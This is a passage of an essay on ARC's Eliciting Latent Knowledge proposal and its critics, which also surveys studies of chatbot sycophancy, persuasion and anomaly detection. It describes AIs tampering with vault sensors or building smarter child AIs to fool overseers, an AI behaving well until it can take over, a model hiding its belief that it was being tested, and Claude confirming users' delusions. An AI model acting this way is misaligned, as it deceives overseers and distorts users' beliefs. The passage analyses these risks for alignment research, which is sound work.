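Earlier that year, Soares came closer to charging that the difficulty is only moved elsewhere, when he discussed a related plan with another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. In that plan, developers first pretend that they have a perfect objective and have hired the devil, who can find the situations in which an AI behaves worst. They then train the bad behavior away. In reality, they would use ELK in place of both the objective and the devil, and catch misbehavior as soon as the AI itself knew about it. Soares doubted that ELK could do this. If it could, he would suspect that the reporter contained dangerous machinery with an alignment problem of its own. On this view, the difficulty has moved into the reporter rather than into human reflection.

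Replying to Soares's review in the comments, Christiano said the reporter is not a separate AI that has to decode a finished alien mind. ARC usually considers a single step of gradient descent and asks how to find a good reporter after the step, given a good one before it. This is a lot like the delegation chain, in which each person only has to judge a slightly later one. Both depend on small steps, and small errors can build up in both.

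Christiano agreed that an AI's abilities might also grow in other ways, and described four:

- The AI might search internally for better hypotheses or plans. Aligning this search would be much like aligning gradient descent, except that developers couldn't reach it directly and would have to train the AI to align it.
- Patterns of thought that gain influence inside the AI might come to dominate it, as in natural selection. This could be harder, because the AI's developers have less control over how the selection works.
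- The AI might work out how to think better. If it was already aligned, it would try to stay aligned as it did so.
- The AI might adopt new algorithms that bring new risks. Christiano considered this a real problem, but an aligned AI would consider it one too and would try to solve it.

He didn't think any of these was fatal to ARC's approach. For new algorithms, he suggested treating the AI like future humans who will face alignment problems of their own, and setting it up to succeed. This defers the problem again, which makes sense if the AI is aligned when it takes over the problem, but Soares doubted that it would be.

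Much of the exchange was about method. Christiano found Soares's warning too vague to work on and asked for a specific way an AI might think that would make ELK fail. Another participant objected that stating a problem concretely can be the hardest part of solving it, and that a researcher who works only on the clear parts may never get to the rest. Christiano replied that by "concrete" he meant examples of the difficulty and an explanation of why particular approaches fail on them, not a formal statement.

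The worry about corrupted deliberation meets this standard better than Soares's does. ARC's own example, in which people slowly lose their judgment in unfamiliar air, specifies a situation, a procedure, and the wrong answer the procedure gives. By Christiano's rule, it belongs on the list of problems to solve.

A blunter critic, in *ELK shaving* (2022), asked how trusting an AI's answer differs from trusting the AI not to deceive people. The difference is that ARC is looking for a training method that would produce an honest reporter however the model happened to think, so people would trust the answers because they trusted the method. But nobody had such a method, so the critic was right that an answer from an ordinary model deserves no more trust than the model does.

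### A copy of human values inside the model

Another reader was much more hopeful and asked what people could do if ELK worked for every question. Older proposals for teaching values to an AI would leave it with two copies of them. One copy would be in the goal that its developers gave it, and the other would be in its model of the world, because an AI that predicts people well presumably has some idea of what they want. The second copy seems easier to get, since developers can train a model to make accurate predictions by comparing the predictions with what actually happens. That suggests a plan with three steps:

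1. Elicit what the model knows about what people really want.
2. Turn that knowledge into a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes.
3. Train an AI to pursue high scores.

The reader who proposed this called it a pipe dream. "What people really want" is much more complex and less clearly defined than whether someone has tampered with a camera. Narrow answers might keep people safe for a while, but the delegation chain would have to accomplish step 2 by building a goal from those answers. The reader thought this idea was pretty crazy but not obviously impossible, and hoped somebody would find a less crazy one.

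The plan also assumes that the model contains human values. It might not if people mostly follow short-term habits and give inconsistent answers about what would be good. Or people might have real values that can't be worked out without a detailed understanding of the brain, which an AI might not need in order to predict what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem makes this second possibility more serious, because an AI could predict people perfectly and still have no stored answer for step 1 to elicit.

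A good reason to prefer narrow questions is that a model that predicts camera footage usually has to track whether people are alive, because dead people look different in later footage. Tracking what those people would want after a century of reflection would help its predictions much less.

A commenter objected to step 3 and returned to Soares's concern. In a game called CoinRun, researchers rewarded an AI for reaching a coin. The reward was correct, but the AI learned to run to the end of the level, even when the coin was somewhere else. So even a good utility function leaves the problem of inner alignment. Developers could keep training the AI after deployment, but that wouldn't help against one that behaved well until it could take over.

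### A diamond that nobody is tracking

*Is ELK enough?* (2022), which came out of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, tests whether a perfect reporter would answer the question about the diamond correctly. In its example plan, the AI permanently tampers with every sensor in the vault, so that the sensors receive exactly the data they would have received if the AI had done nothing. The post calls this "going into the matrix," after the film in which people unknowingly live in a simulation. After the tampering, nothing that happens to the real diamond will affect what the sensors show.

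The predictor is trained only to predict the sensor data. Before the tampering, it needs a variable for the position of the real diamond. Afterwards, it needs one for the diamond in the fake data, which behaves just as the real one would have if the AI had left everything alone. An efficient predictor could use the same variable for both and stop tracking the real diamond. If someone then asks whether the diamond is in the vault, the reporter will translate that variable into a yes, even if a thief has taken the diamond.

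It would be better to ask whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. The predictor must have detected the tampering, since it can stop tracking the real diamond only if it predicts that the sensors will never show the diamond again.

In the next case, the AI builds a "child" AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't predict what the child will do, but it can predict that the sensor data will look as though nothing had happened. Similarly, someone playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can't predict his moves but can predict that he will win. The predictor may not work out whether the child tampers with the sensors, so even the better question could get a false answer. People would have to ask whether the AI had built a child that could tamper with the sensors.

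In both cases some question exposes the problem, but each question is further from the one people care about, and there may be more such cases. The difficulty doesn't come from complicated values, since everyone agrees on what it means for a diamond to be in a vault.

These cases fall outside the task ARC set itself. Nothing in the efficient predictor tracks the real diamond, so by Christiano and colleagues' standard, its wrong answer would not count as a failure to report latent knowledge. A method could solve ELK as ARC defined it, and people could still lose the diamond.

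A commenter replied that an AI can't use information it doesn't have, so it couldn't exploit its ignorance to betray anyone. But in ARC's setup the predictor is separate from the planner, the part that searches for actions, and the planner might have information the predictor lacks. The commenter had imagined a single network doing most of the computation, with small attachments for predicting, planning and reporting. The reporter could then use any information the planner had. The post's author accepted this and narrowed the conclusion to systems in which the reporter has no access to the planner's internals, adding that the ELK report never mentioned this requirement. The commenter thought a separate planner was obviously doomed anyway, because it is easy to plagiarize an essay and hard to detect the plagiarism from the essay alone.

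The same thing could happen to a person in a delegation chain. If M, the AI in ARC's proposal, takes over the cameras in the user's house, it might stop tracking the real user and report that she had dinner because the woman in the fake footage did. ARC's questions about causal history would reveal this, because M couldn't honestly say that a working camera had recorded her.

The child AI is harder to deal with, because an AI competing for influence will often have good reasons to build something smarter than itself. If the user rejected every plan whose results M can't follow, rivals who accepted such plans might overtake her, which ARC's plan is meant to prevent.

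### What human concepts point to

Wentworth described a more general form of the translation problem in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), about a year before the ELK report. He begins with an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks which they prefer. In one world, there is a genocide in a country that rarely makes the news. If none of the pictures show it, the person will rank that world as highly as a peaceful one. If a few show mass graves on a news broadcast, the person will rank the world low, and the AI may learn that people prefer genocides that stay out of the news.

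People want others to be happy, and just believing that others are happy isn't enough for them. Wentworth models a person as an agent with a utility function, u, that depends on a set of variables, X. The agent never observes most of these variables directly, so it infers that there are trees, cars and other people from what it sees and hears. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility, E[u(X)], given what it knows. Its choices depend on this estimate, but it cares about u(X) itself, which it may never find out.

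The agent doesn't have to calculate all of u either. If u is a sum of many terms and a decision affects only one of them, the agent can compare its options on that term alone. This is how someone can care about a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about them. It also means an AI may learn nothing from that person's behavior about how much they care about the stranger.

The variables in X belong to the person's picture of the world, which may be wrong. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy. If the AI adopts the person's picture, it will make bad predictions. If it uses its own picture, which has no ghosts, part of the person's utility function is undefined. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, a person's concepts refer to, and what it means for them to refer to anything.

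Christiano and colleagues called this "essentially equivalent" to ontology identification, the problem of mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. They and Wentworth both thought this problem was most of outer alignment. Christiano and colleagues considered putting "narrow ontology identification" in the title of their report.

The two versions may differ in how narrow they are. ARC needs a translation for concepts such as "alive" and "the same chair" in cases where the right answer is clear. Wentworth wants to know what any human concept refers to, if it refers to anything at all, because anything that people care about can be part of u. ARC also said it was setting aside a related problem called model splintering, which is how to carry a goal over from one model of the world to another when the two only partly match. Its researchers described this problem as, in a sense,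 the "other half" of ontology identification.

Translating the remaining concepts may itself require knowing a person's values. Abram Demski, whose posts gave the pointers problem its name, thought that researchers shouldn't impose a general method for matching concepts, because the right method depends on what the person wants. Suppose two people leave food out for the ghosts of their grandparents and then learn that there are no ghosts. One feels foolish and stops, while the other realizes that she did it to honor her grandparents and continues. An AI that translated "keep the ghosts happy" the same way for both would misinterpret at least one of them. For concepts like this one, the critics who call ARC's plan circular have a point. ARC would answer that the delegates can decide for themselves how to handle such concepts.

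A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* suggested treating people as learners who start with a rough picture of the world and fill in the details later. A function r scores the states in the rough picture, and a function ι translates each state s of a more detailed theory into the rough picture. The score of s is then r(ι(s)), whichever detailed theory turns out to be true. Someone who cares about water can keep caring about it after learning that it consists of molecules. But the approach requires every detailed theory to fit the rough picture, and a theory without ghosts won't fit a picture in which ghosts must exist.

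Wentworth wanted readers to learn that "it's not the 'values' part that's conceptually difficult, it's the 'pointers' part." If he is right, the conservation charge is much weaker, since a solution to ELK would deal with the hardest part and leave something easier. But his model begins with an agent that already has a utility function. Carlsmith's humans have only habits and conflicting desires, which different ways of reflecting would turn into different utility functions. So Wentworth makes a good case that pointing to values is hard, but his example doesn't show that the values themselves are easy.

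### Desires that people would disown

Somebody later asked what ARC would do with a solution to ELK, in a thread called *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* (2022). Christiano answered that ARC hoped to train AI systems on how much people like the actions the systems propose. If the people judging the actions knew everything the AI knew, this would be ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings. ELK is for cases where the AI understands something the judges don't.

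Another participant worried about the judges themselves, because people have desires they would rather not have and might lose if they could see clearly what was going on in their own brains. Some people want to hurt others to get ahead and would resist any attempt to stop them. An AI that gave everyone more of what they currently want could make those desires permanent on an enormous scale.

Christiano replied that he would be happy if AI gave people the time, space and safety to work out what they want, and kept their options open in the meantime. He said ARC's work was no substitute for people deciding how to reflect and what to value. If AI was going to take part in that process, he wanted people to choose when and how, rather than accept whatever effects it had on their values because they had to deploy it to stay competitive. Every proposal he had seen for replacing moral deliberation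 with AI seemed really bad to him.

This is a good answer for someone whose unwanted desires mainly affect themselves. A person who is jealous and wishes they weren't can use the extra time to grow out of it. It helps less with someone who wants to ruin a rival this week, because the rival can't wait for that person to become wiser. The rival has to rely on ARC's assumption that AI systems will do "the basics" by current moral standards. An AI might refuse to help with an assault, but current standards allow people to harm each other in many legal ways, such as driving a competitor out of business, and a powerful AI would make those much more effective. The participant had asked for a tool to help people and their AIs find ways to get along that neither would find alone, but Christiano's answer leaves that task to people.

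Another comment in the thread may give the clearest statement of how the work is divided, describing ELK as one part of getting good feedback from people. The more ambitious the version of ELK, the simpler the rest of the system can be. For example, suppose a solution had to make people actually understand what the AI told them. Developers could then train an AI on people's approval and expect good results, because people would understand what they were approving.

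Narrow ELK is at the other end of this range. It requires much less of the reporter, so the delegation chain has to do more, including averaging over possible worlds and making judgments about familiar surroundings. If the comment is right, making ELK narrower doesn't reduce the total work. It can still make the work easier, because researchers may be able to make progress on one part without waiting for the other.

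### When moving a difficulty is progress

A person who hires an accountant no longer has to understand tax law and only has to choose the accountant, which is usually a much smaller problem. The choice can wait until taxes are due, and anyone who chooses badly can find somebody else next year. These advantages would disappear if choosing well required a thorough knowledge of tax law, or if the accountant controlled everything the client read about accountants.

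ARC's move passes the test of size for the questions near the start of the chain. Asking whether someone replaced the user with a double is much easier than writing down everything that makes a life good, and the user can turn down doubtful cases, as ARC's argument for local checks requires. Solving ELK would also remove a difficulty that other plans share. Christiano and colleagues noted that people optimistic about alignment seem to believe either that ELK will be easy or that weaker AIs will help solve it before it becomes serious. They had met nobody who was content to leave ELK unsolved and let AIs build a complicated factory in Tanzania without knowing whether it was making drones to kill everyone.

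It is less clear whether the rest can wait. The ELK report lists seven groups of problems it does not address. Most of them come up again in the delegation chain, and many need an answer before the AI acts.

| Problem that ARC set aside | Where it comes up again | When people need an answer |
|---|---|---|
| The complexity and incoherence of human values | Delegates disagree with one another and with their earlier selves | Mostly later, but the AI needs a rule for combining their scores at the start |
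| The incentives of powerful optimizers | The AI could make people easy to please | At the start |
| What "agency" and "corrigibility" (accepting correction) mean | The AI has to wait for people and let them change its instructions | At the start |
| Milder forms of optimization, and Goodharting | The AI searches for plans that pass the user's checks | At the start |
| Designing a philosophically competent reasoner | Late delegates judge the far future | Later |
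| Counterfactuals and decision theory | The AI compares worlds that it will never bring about | At the start |
| What "honesty" and "understanding" a model mean | The reporter answers the user's questions | At the start, as part of ELK |

ARC's researchers expected some of these problems to come up while they worked on ELK. They thought it was much harder to solve a problem, or even to say what a solution should look like, without a concrete situation that called for one. That is a sensible way to order research. The list also doesn't count against ARC's plan in particular, since most plans for powerful AI will run into several of the same problems. But these problems do mean that honest answers let us leave less to our future selves than the plan suggests. Some people still want to work on the postponed question directly. *The open problems of the AI alignment field and their cruxes*, an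 August 2026 overview, suggests that coherent extrapolated volition "may deserve a second look."

A question can safely wait if every reasonable answer recommends the same action today. Suppose ARC can't decide whether to trust delegates who have kept to familiar surroundings or delegates who have had the best education. Both groups will want the AI to keep people alive and gather resources, so the AI can do that while people think about which group to trust. This argument covers much of what ARC wants from an AI in its early years, and it is the best reason to believe that the plan really postpones such questions.

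This approach stops working when the AI has to decide whether to offer every child a brilliant AI tutor. The two groups may well disagree, and the decision will affect what the children grow up to believe, including about tutors. Deciding to withhold the tutors also has consequences, because children without them may fall behind children who have them.

People also have to be able to correct a bad choice. Armstrong raised this worry when he objected to leaving every problem to wiser versions of ourselves. Later delegates can move a power station that the AI builds in the wrong place. But if the AI raises a generation that no longer cares about something important, the people who would have to notice the mistake are the ones it changed. Keeping some communities without tutors would leave some people who could object, but the AI would then have to decide how much weight to give their objections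 against everyone else's views.

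## 2023 to 2026: what language models show about these concepts

The disputes of 2021 and 2022 relied mostly on imagined cases. Once language models came into wide use, researchers could measure some of what those cases described. ARC's plan needs someone to judge whether people are safe, whether they are still human, and whether their deliberation is uncorrupted. Research on language models has produced some evidence about safety, more about deliberation, and hardly any about who counts as human, because the hard cases there, such as perfect doubles and uploaded minds, remain imaginary.

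### Asking a model what is good

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that specifying values was turning out to be easier than Yudkowsky, Soares and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had suggested. His evidence was GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released that year. It generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what people meant even when their literal words allowed something else.

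Barnett distinguished understanding human values from having a function that people can use to evaluate outcomes. He did not claim that anyone at MIRI thought an AI would fail to understand human values. An AI might know exactly what people want but lie about it or say nothing. Value specification, as he used the term, requires a function that openly evaluates outcomes. He thought GPT-4 could do this nearly as well as an average person for outcomes described in text, and that later models would do it for more than text. Developers could then, in principle, connect the function to a system that maximizes it. Getting an AI to care about the function would still be a separate problem.

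One of Barnett's examples comes from a 2017 talk by Soares. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares had called this fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future models to fail dramatically at such a task. A year later, he regretted his careless wording but kept his conclusion. He wrote that people around 2015 commonly imagined an AI that would pursue a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually carry out instructions as their users intend.

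Much depends on whether "as well as an average person" is good enough. Barnett defended this standard by citing Yudkowsky's own essay about wishes, which describes the missing information as the judgments the owner of the Outcome Pump would make. A person doesn't need superhuman moral judgment to see that the mother should leave the building alive and unburned.

Barnett's argument weakens the simplest version of the circularity charge against ARC. GPT-4 learned to use the word "safe" sensibly from human writing, without anyone first having to define it or write a theory of value. If a model can tell that a burned mother is a worse outcome than an unhurt one, it can presumably tell whether a description of tomorrow includes a missed meal. Barnett also goes further than ARC, because he would ask the model directly how good an outcome is, a question ARC's researchers considered far too broad.

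### Understanding a value and aiming at it

Yudkowsky replied that the hard part had always been getting everything people want into an AI's preferences, not predicting what they want. He said developers have no reliable way to put anything there. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be part of the machine if anyone could build one but give little reason to hope that anyone can.

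Another participant explained why preferences might be harder to get right than predictions. An AI with false beliefs about psychology will make mistakes that training can correct. But an AI that cares nothing for people can be just as good at astrophysics or economics, so success at those tasks won't correct its preferences.

Barnett replied that Yudkowsky had missed his point, since Barnett had already separated understanding from caring. He is right to separate them when judging the reduction, because ARC's chain defines a goal, and a better definition won't help if nobody can make an AI adopt a goal.

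Soares's reply is a bigger problem for Barnett because it concerns the definition. Soares recalled predicting in late 2021 or early 2022 that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. The models' good answers therefore didn't surprise him, and he did not count them as much evidence. He thought the difficulty begins with cases that people can't easily judge with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

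Suppose an AI is unsure whether its goal is what people value or what people rate highly. It could find out by constructing an outcome that looks good to people but isn't. If people rate it highly, the AI learns that the two goals are different and that the ratings reward the wrong one. Ordinary cases can't reveal this, because people usually rate highly what they value. ARC's two reporters are hard to tell apart for the same reason.

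Soares also rejected the average person as a standard, because he did not think ordinary people could directly name something that a superintelligence could safely optimize. In his view, what a person would want from a strange, distant future is implicit in how they reflect and resolve their inner conflicts, and is not stored as simply as the concept of a tree. He would first aim a powerful AI at a much more limited task, but his best guess was that developers should eventually define the goal indirectly. On this question he is closer to ARC than to Barnett.

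But Soares expected significantly worse results if an AI deferred to its own model of a careful human instead of a real one, because subtle flaws in how the model represents human reflection would grow into large differences in what it finally recommends. This warning applies to ARC's chain, where the AI predicts what H1, H2 and all the later delegates would say. The flaws do more damage if the AI has to make an irreversible choice before anyone has reflected than if it uses these predictions only to decide that it should keep people safe and wait, since real people will then do the reflecting.

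Someone in the same discussion reduced Barnett's argument to writing a short program that tells the AI to call a language model and ask it what is good. Another person pointed out that the program could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers. A third replied that the stranger would be slow and know nothing about the situation, while a language model built into the AI could have access to all of the AI's information.

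That would be a large advantage, but GPT-4's answers don't show that anyone can get it, because GPT-4 judged outcomes that people had described to it. In the SmartVault, the footage may be false, which would make even a sensible judgment of it worthless. Even if an AI uses the word "safe" as people do, what the word refers to in the AI's model of the world remains an open question, known as the pointers problem. As of December 2026, researchers can translate some of a model's internal activity into readable text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found cases where Claude, a language model from Anthropic, believed it was being tested but did not say so. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) considers better tools for inspecting a model's internal activity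 increasingly urgent, because newer models can do more of their thinking without putting it into words.

### Conversations that could distort someone's judgment

Barnett's evidence concerns judgments about outcomes. The largest body of evidence on a separate question, whether people can recognize corrupted deliberation, comes from ordinary conversations with a chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer, when they wrote it.

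They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might not mislead them about the facts but still pressure them, without their noticing, into ranking economic needs above the forest. Or the person might understand the facts and care about the forest, but have the chatbot write a public comment that doesn't express their view.

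This is close to what a delegate in ARC's chain would have to avoid, but it is hard to measure because a transcript rarely shows someone's authentic values. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured the potential for distortion. They compare it to a visit to the doctor, who controls the patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. The potential for harm is always there, but whether harm occurs depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their own best interest.

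One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential for distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

| What the conversation might distort | What counts as severe | Share of conversations with severe potential | Share with signs that it happened |
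|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions to the AI, in several areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

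These figures are rough, and the researchers warn against treating the rates as precise. The rating model came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but that isn't very hard on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level for all but the severe ones.

Sharma and colleagues found no actual distortion in value judgments, but this is weak evidence about how often it happens. Their method could detect distortion only if the user recognized the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. It would miss anyone whose values had changed and who was happy with the change, which is the kind of corruption ARC's researchers worried about most.

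The AI rarely invented things outright. More often, users brought a suspicion and the AI agreed with it. In one group of conversations, people who thought someone was following them described technical glitches and coincidences, and Claude called these proof of a conspiracy. In another, people asked whether their partner was manipulative or whether they themselves were in the wrong, and Claude gave confident verdicts. The users mostly accepted them, and some ended relationships as a result.

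### What users thought of these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, and the same was true for value judgments and for actions.

The ratings were different when there were signs of actual harm. Users whose actions or value judgments had visibly gone against their own values gave far fewer thumbs-up than average. Some had sent a message Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me." But users who had come to believe something false still gave more thumbs-up than average, and most kept believing it.

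Nobody asked the same users to rate the same conversation again after a week or a year, so the ratings don't show whether people approved at first and regretted it later. The low ratings come from conversations in which people had already expressed regret. Users who regretted a conversation and never returned to it don't appear in those figures. The people who leave ratings may also differ from other users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less flattering answer to the same question. The researchers also mention that the higher ratings might reflect a considered wish to let someone else decide.

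Another experiment tested whether selecting for approval makes distortion more common. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts the reply people would prefer. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over someone's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and used a standard preference model to select among them. Choosing from more replies barely changed the rate of distorting answers, so the preference model gave little protection against them. The preference model's developers had trained it to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and 32 replies is a tiny search compared with the one ARC's AI would carry out.

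### Nine minutes with a persuasive chatbot

People who use Claude choose what to talk about, so a study of their conversations can't easily separate what the chatbot changed from what they already thought, but an experiment can. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to move them toward a particular position, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations averaged nine minutes and covered 707 issues.

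The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation. The control group shows by experiment what similar people would have thought without the influence, which ARC's averaging remedy would try to predict.

In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained, so most of the influence had worn off. That is mildly good news for a long delegation chain, which can survive frequent small errors if people recover from them. But whether they recover depends on how often they are influenced again. Suppose each conversation moves someone 10 points and 40% of any shift remains after a month. With one conversation a month, the total shift levels off at 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. With one a day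 and the same rate of fading, the total would pass 100 points in under two weeks if the shifts simply added up. Real opinions can't move off the scale, so later conversations must have less effect, but the example shows why a one-month follow-up to brief persuasion is weak evidence about people who talk to an AI every day.

The experiment also tested what makes a model more persuasive. Giving the model information about the participant's background and opinions added less than half a point on average. Choosing among many possible replies helped some models more. The researchers trained a model to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind, generated at least 12 replies at every turn, and used the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points for the open models tested, and made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as a much larger one from a leading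 company. For the leading companies' models, the average gain was only 0.6 points.

Selecting for changed minds therefore had an effect with as few as 12 candidates, whereas selecting among 32 with Sharma's preference model had little effect. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differed, but it suggests that the selection criterion can matter as much as the number of candidates. This is relevant to ARC's AI, which could also make its plans score well by changing people's minds.

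Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence was the most effective instruction, raising the average effect on opinions from 8.3 points to 10.6. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Honest answers to narrow questions would be useful here, because a user could ask which claims were false. They would be less useful against a speaker who stated only facts but left out everything on the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far opinions moved, not whether people had learned something or were manipulated.

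### How well people agree about manipulation

If people could reliably recognize manipulation when they saw it, a delegate could show the AI some examples and ask it to watch for more. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) describes a test in which five college students read dialogues, decided whether each contained mental manipulation, and named the techniques. Their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.429. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

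κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the share of pairs of raters who agree and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. On a yes-or-no question where half of all answers are yes, chance alone produces 50% agreement, and a kappa of 0.429 means that two raters agree about 71% of the time.

The students had little trouble with anger, shaming and persuasion, but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. A user who rejected only the obvious cases would therefore let the subtle ones through. However, the students found it easier to agree on dialogues without manipulation, which gives some support to ARC's conservative check.

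*CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behavior in conversations with language models, compares human scores with those of an AI judge on 1,680 dialogues. Some human raters gave scores from 0 to 120, while the AI's scores were mostly between 20 and 40. To correct for such differences, the paper rescales each rater's scores to the same average and spread. The human and AI scores then correlated at 0.459, so one accounts for only about 21% of the variation in the other.

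The researchers call this strong evidence that the AI judge is reliable. Their statistics rule out chance, but a lot of disagreement remains. The adjustment also removes a disagreement that matters to ARC. A daily check needs a limit on how much manipulation is acceptable, and two people who rank every dialogue in the same order can still set different limits.

By comparison, when Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers count the factual claims in conversations, their counts correlated at 0.87. The studies used different material, so comparing 0.87 with 0.459 is only a rough comparison, but the gap fits ARC's distinction between questions with plain answers and questions that require a judgment about influence.

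### A day that passes the check

Suppose a woman half suspects that her neighbors are spying on her. She could spend the evening talking to a chatbot that tells her she is right, or she could read a novel and go to bed. Either way she wakes up fed, unhurt and obviously the same person, but after talking to the chatbot she is grateful that somebody finally believes her. An AI that scored the two evenings by her approval the next morning would score the one with the chatbot higher.

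ARC's chain has some protection against this, because today's user chooses tomorrow's delegate before the conversation takes place. She can ask her own AI whether the neighbors are really spying on her, which is a question of fact, and an honest AI will say no. She might then choose the novel. But she has to think of asking, and the people in Sharma's study were mostly looking for agreement. A user who wants to hear that she is right may see no reason to avoid an evening conversation that tells her so.

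Honest answers help less if the chatbot changes a value judgment. Suppose a man asks whether his partner is too selfish to live with, and the chatbot tells him that he deserves better. He leaves, and the next day he is relieved. Today's user can learn everything that happened, including every word of the conversation, and still not know whether the chatbot helped him see what he wanted or replaced his judgment with its own. People who read the same transcript might well disagree about this. The day would still pass a 24-hour check for injury, false beliefs and unhappiness.

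A cautious user could reject every day on which a delegate lets an AI make moral judgments for them. Whether a delegate did this is easier to check than whether the judgments were the delegate's own. The rule would have excluded the man's conversation, but it would also exclude a lot of good advice. Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to someone is not a problem in itself, since children appropriately defer to their parents and patients to their doctors. The rule also covers only cases that look like a request for a verdict, and a more capable system might change someone's values without giving one.

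None of these studies followed people long enough to show whether such changes last. Sharma's team looked at single conversations, and Hackenburg's team followed up after a month. Sharma and colleagues compare the gradual loss of one's own judgment to relationships in which people lose themselves and realize it only years later. If the realization takes three years, a chain of daily choices will have passed through more than a thousand delegates by then, and each of them may have had no complaint about the day before.

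## 2022 to 2026: doubts from inside the Alignment Research Center

The delegation chain needs honest answers, and ARC's 2021 report ended without a training method that was sure to produce them. Over the following year, ARC's researchers dropped most of the methods they had considered and concentrated on examining the reasons behind a model's predictions. Christiano (2022) described this approach, developed with his colleague Mark Xu, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. In a comment, he noted its similarity to the 2021 appendix on narrow elicitation. ARC had "given up on the easy outs," he wrote, and was trying to define formally what it means for something to happen for the typical reason.

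### Looking safe for the usual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection begins with a large set of cases in which the camera shows the diamond and the diamond really is in the vault. Researchers then look inside the predictor for an explanation of why it predicts that picture. If the predictor works like a simulation of physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off atoms that stay in the same arrangement. Researchers check whether the same explanation still applies when the AI proposes a new plan and the predicted footage again shows the diamond.

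Suppose a robber takes the diamond between two frames of video and leaves a fake that reflects light the same way. The picture stays the same because the robber made the fake to match, so the normal explanation no longer applies. It wouldn't apply to an atom-for-atom replica either. A diamond's atoms normally stay where they are because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a huge disturbance happened to leave an identical arrangement. Christiano suggested that if a robber did something and the diamond still appeared on camera for the normal reason, people could define that as not stealing it.

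The method would therefore compare causes instead of defining "safe". People would give examples of a safe diamond, and the explanation would come from the predictor's own workings. Christiano didn't work through the case he ultimately cared about, people who look safe on camera, but he thought it would be similar.

An explanation usually includes several reasons, each accounting for a share of the training cases. Researchers may not know which reasons are bad, but if they chose the cases carefully, they may be confident that the bad ones account for no more than a small share, ε (0.1% in this invented example). Any group of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the cases might then be the complete list of good ones. To be cautious, ARC would accept a new case only if every such group explains it.

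| Why the diamond looks safe | Share of training cases | Share covered without this reason | Verdict on a new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 97% | 3% | Normal |
| Guards stop a thief | 2.95% | 97.05% | Normal |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.05% | 99.95% | Suspicious |
| A new invention stops a thief | None | 100% | Suspicious |

A list that omits tampering still covers more than the required 99.9% of cases, so the method flags any new case of tampering. A list that omits the guards covers too few cases, so the method treats guards as normal. Nothing in the calculation refers to theft or safety. Real explanations don't divide this neatly, though, and ARC did not yet have a precise definition of an explanation.

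### Choosing the examples

Somebody still has to choose the training cases. If tampering caused 1% of them, the method would treat tampering as normal. Xu told Daniel Filan in a 2023 interview that he wanted to assume a clean set of cases, in which the AI never does anything bad. That assumption is reasonable when the question is whether the diamond is in the vault, because people can open the vault and look, or when the question is whether someone ate yesterday.

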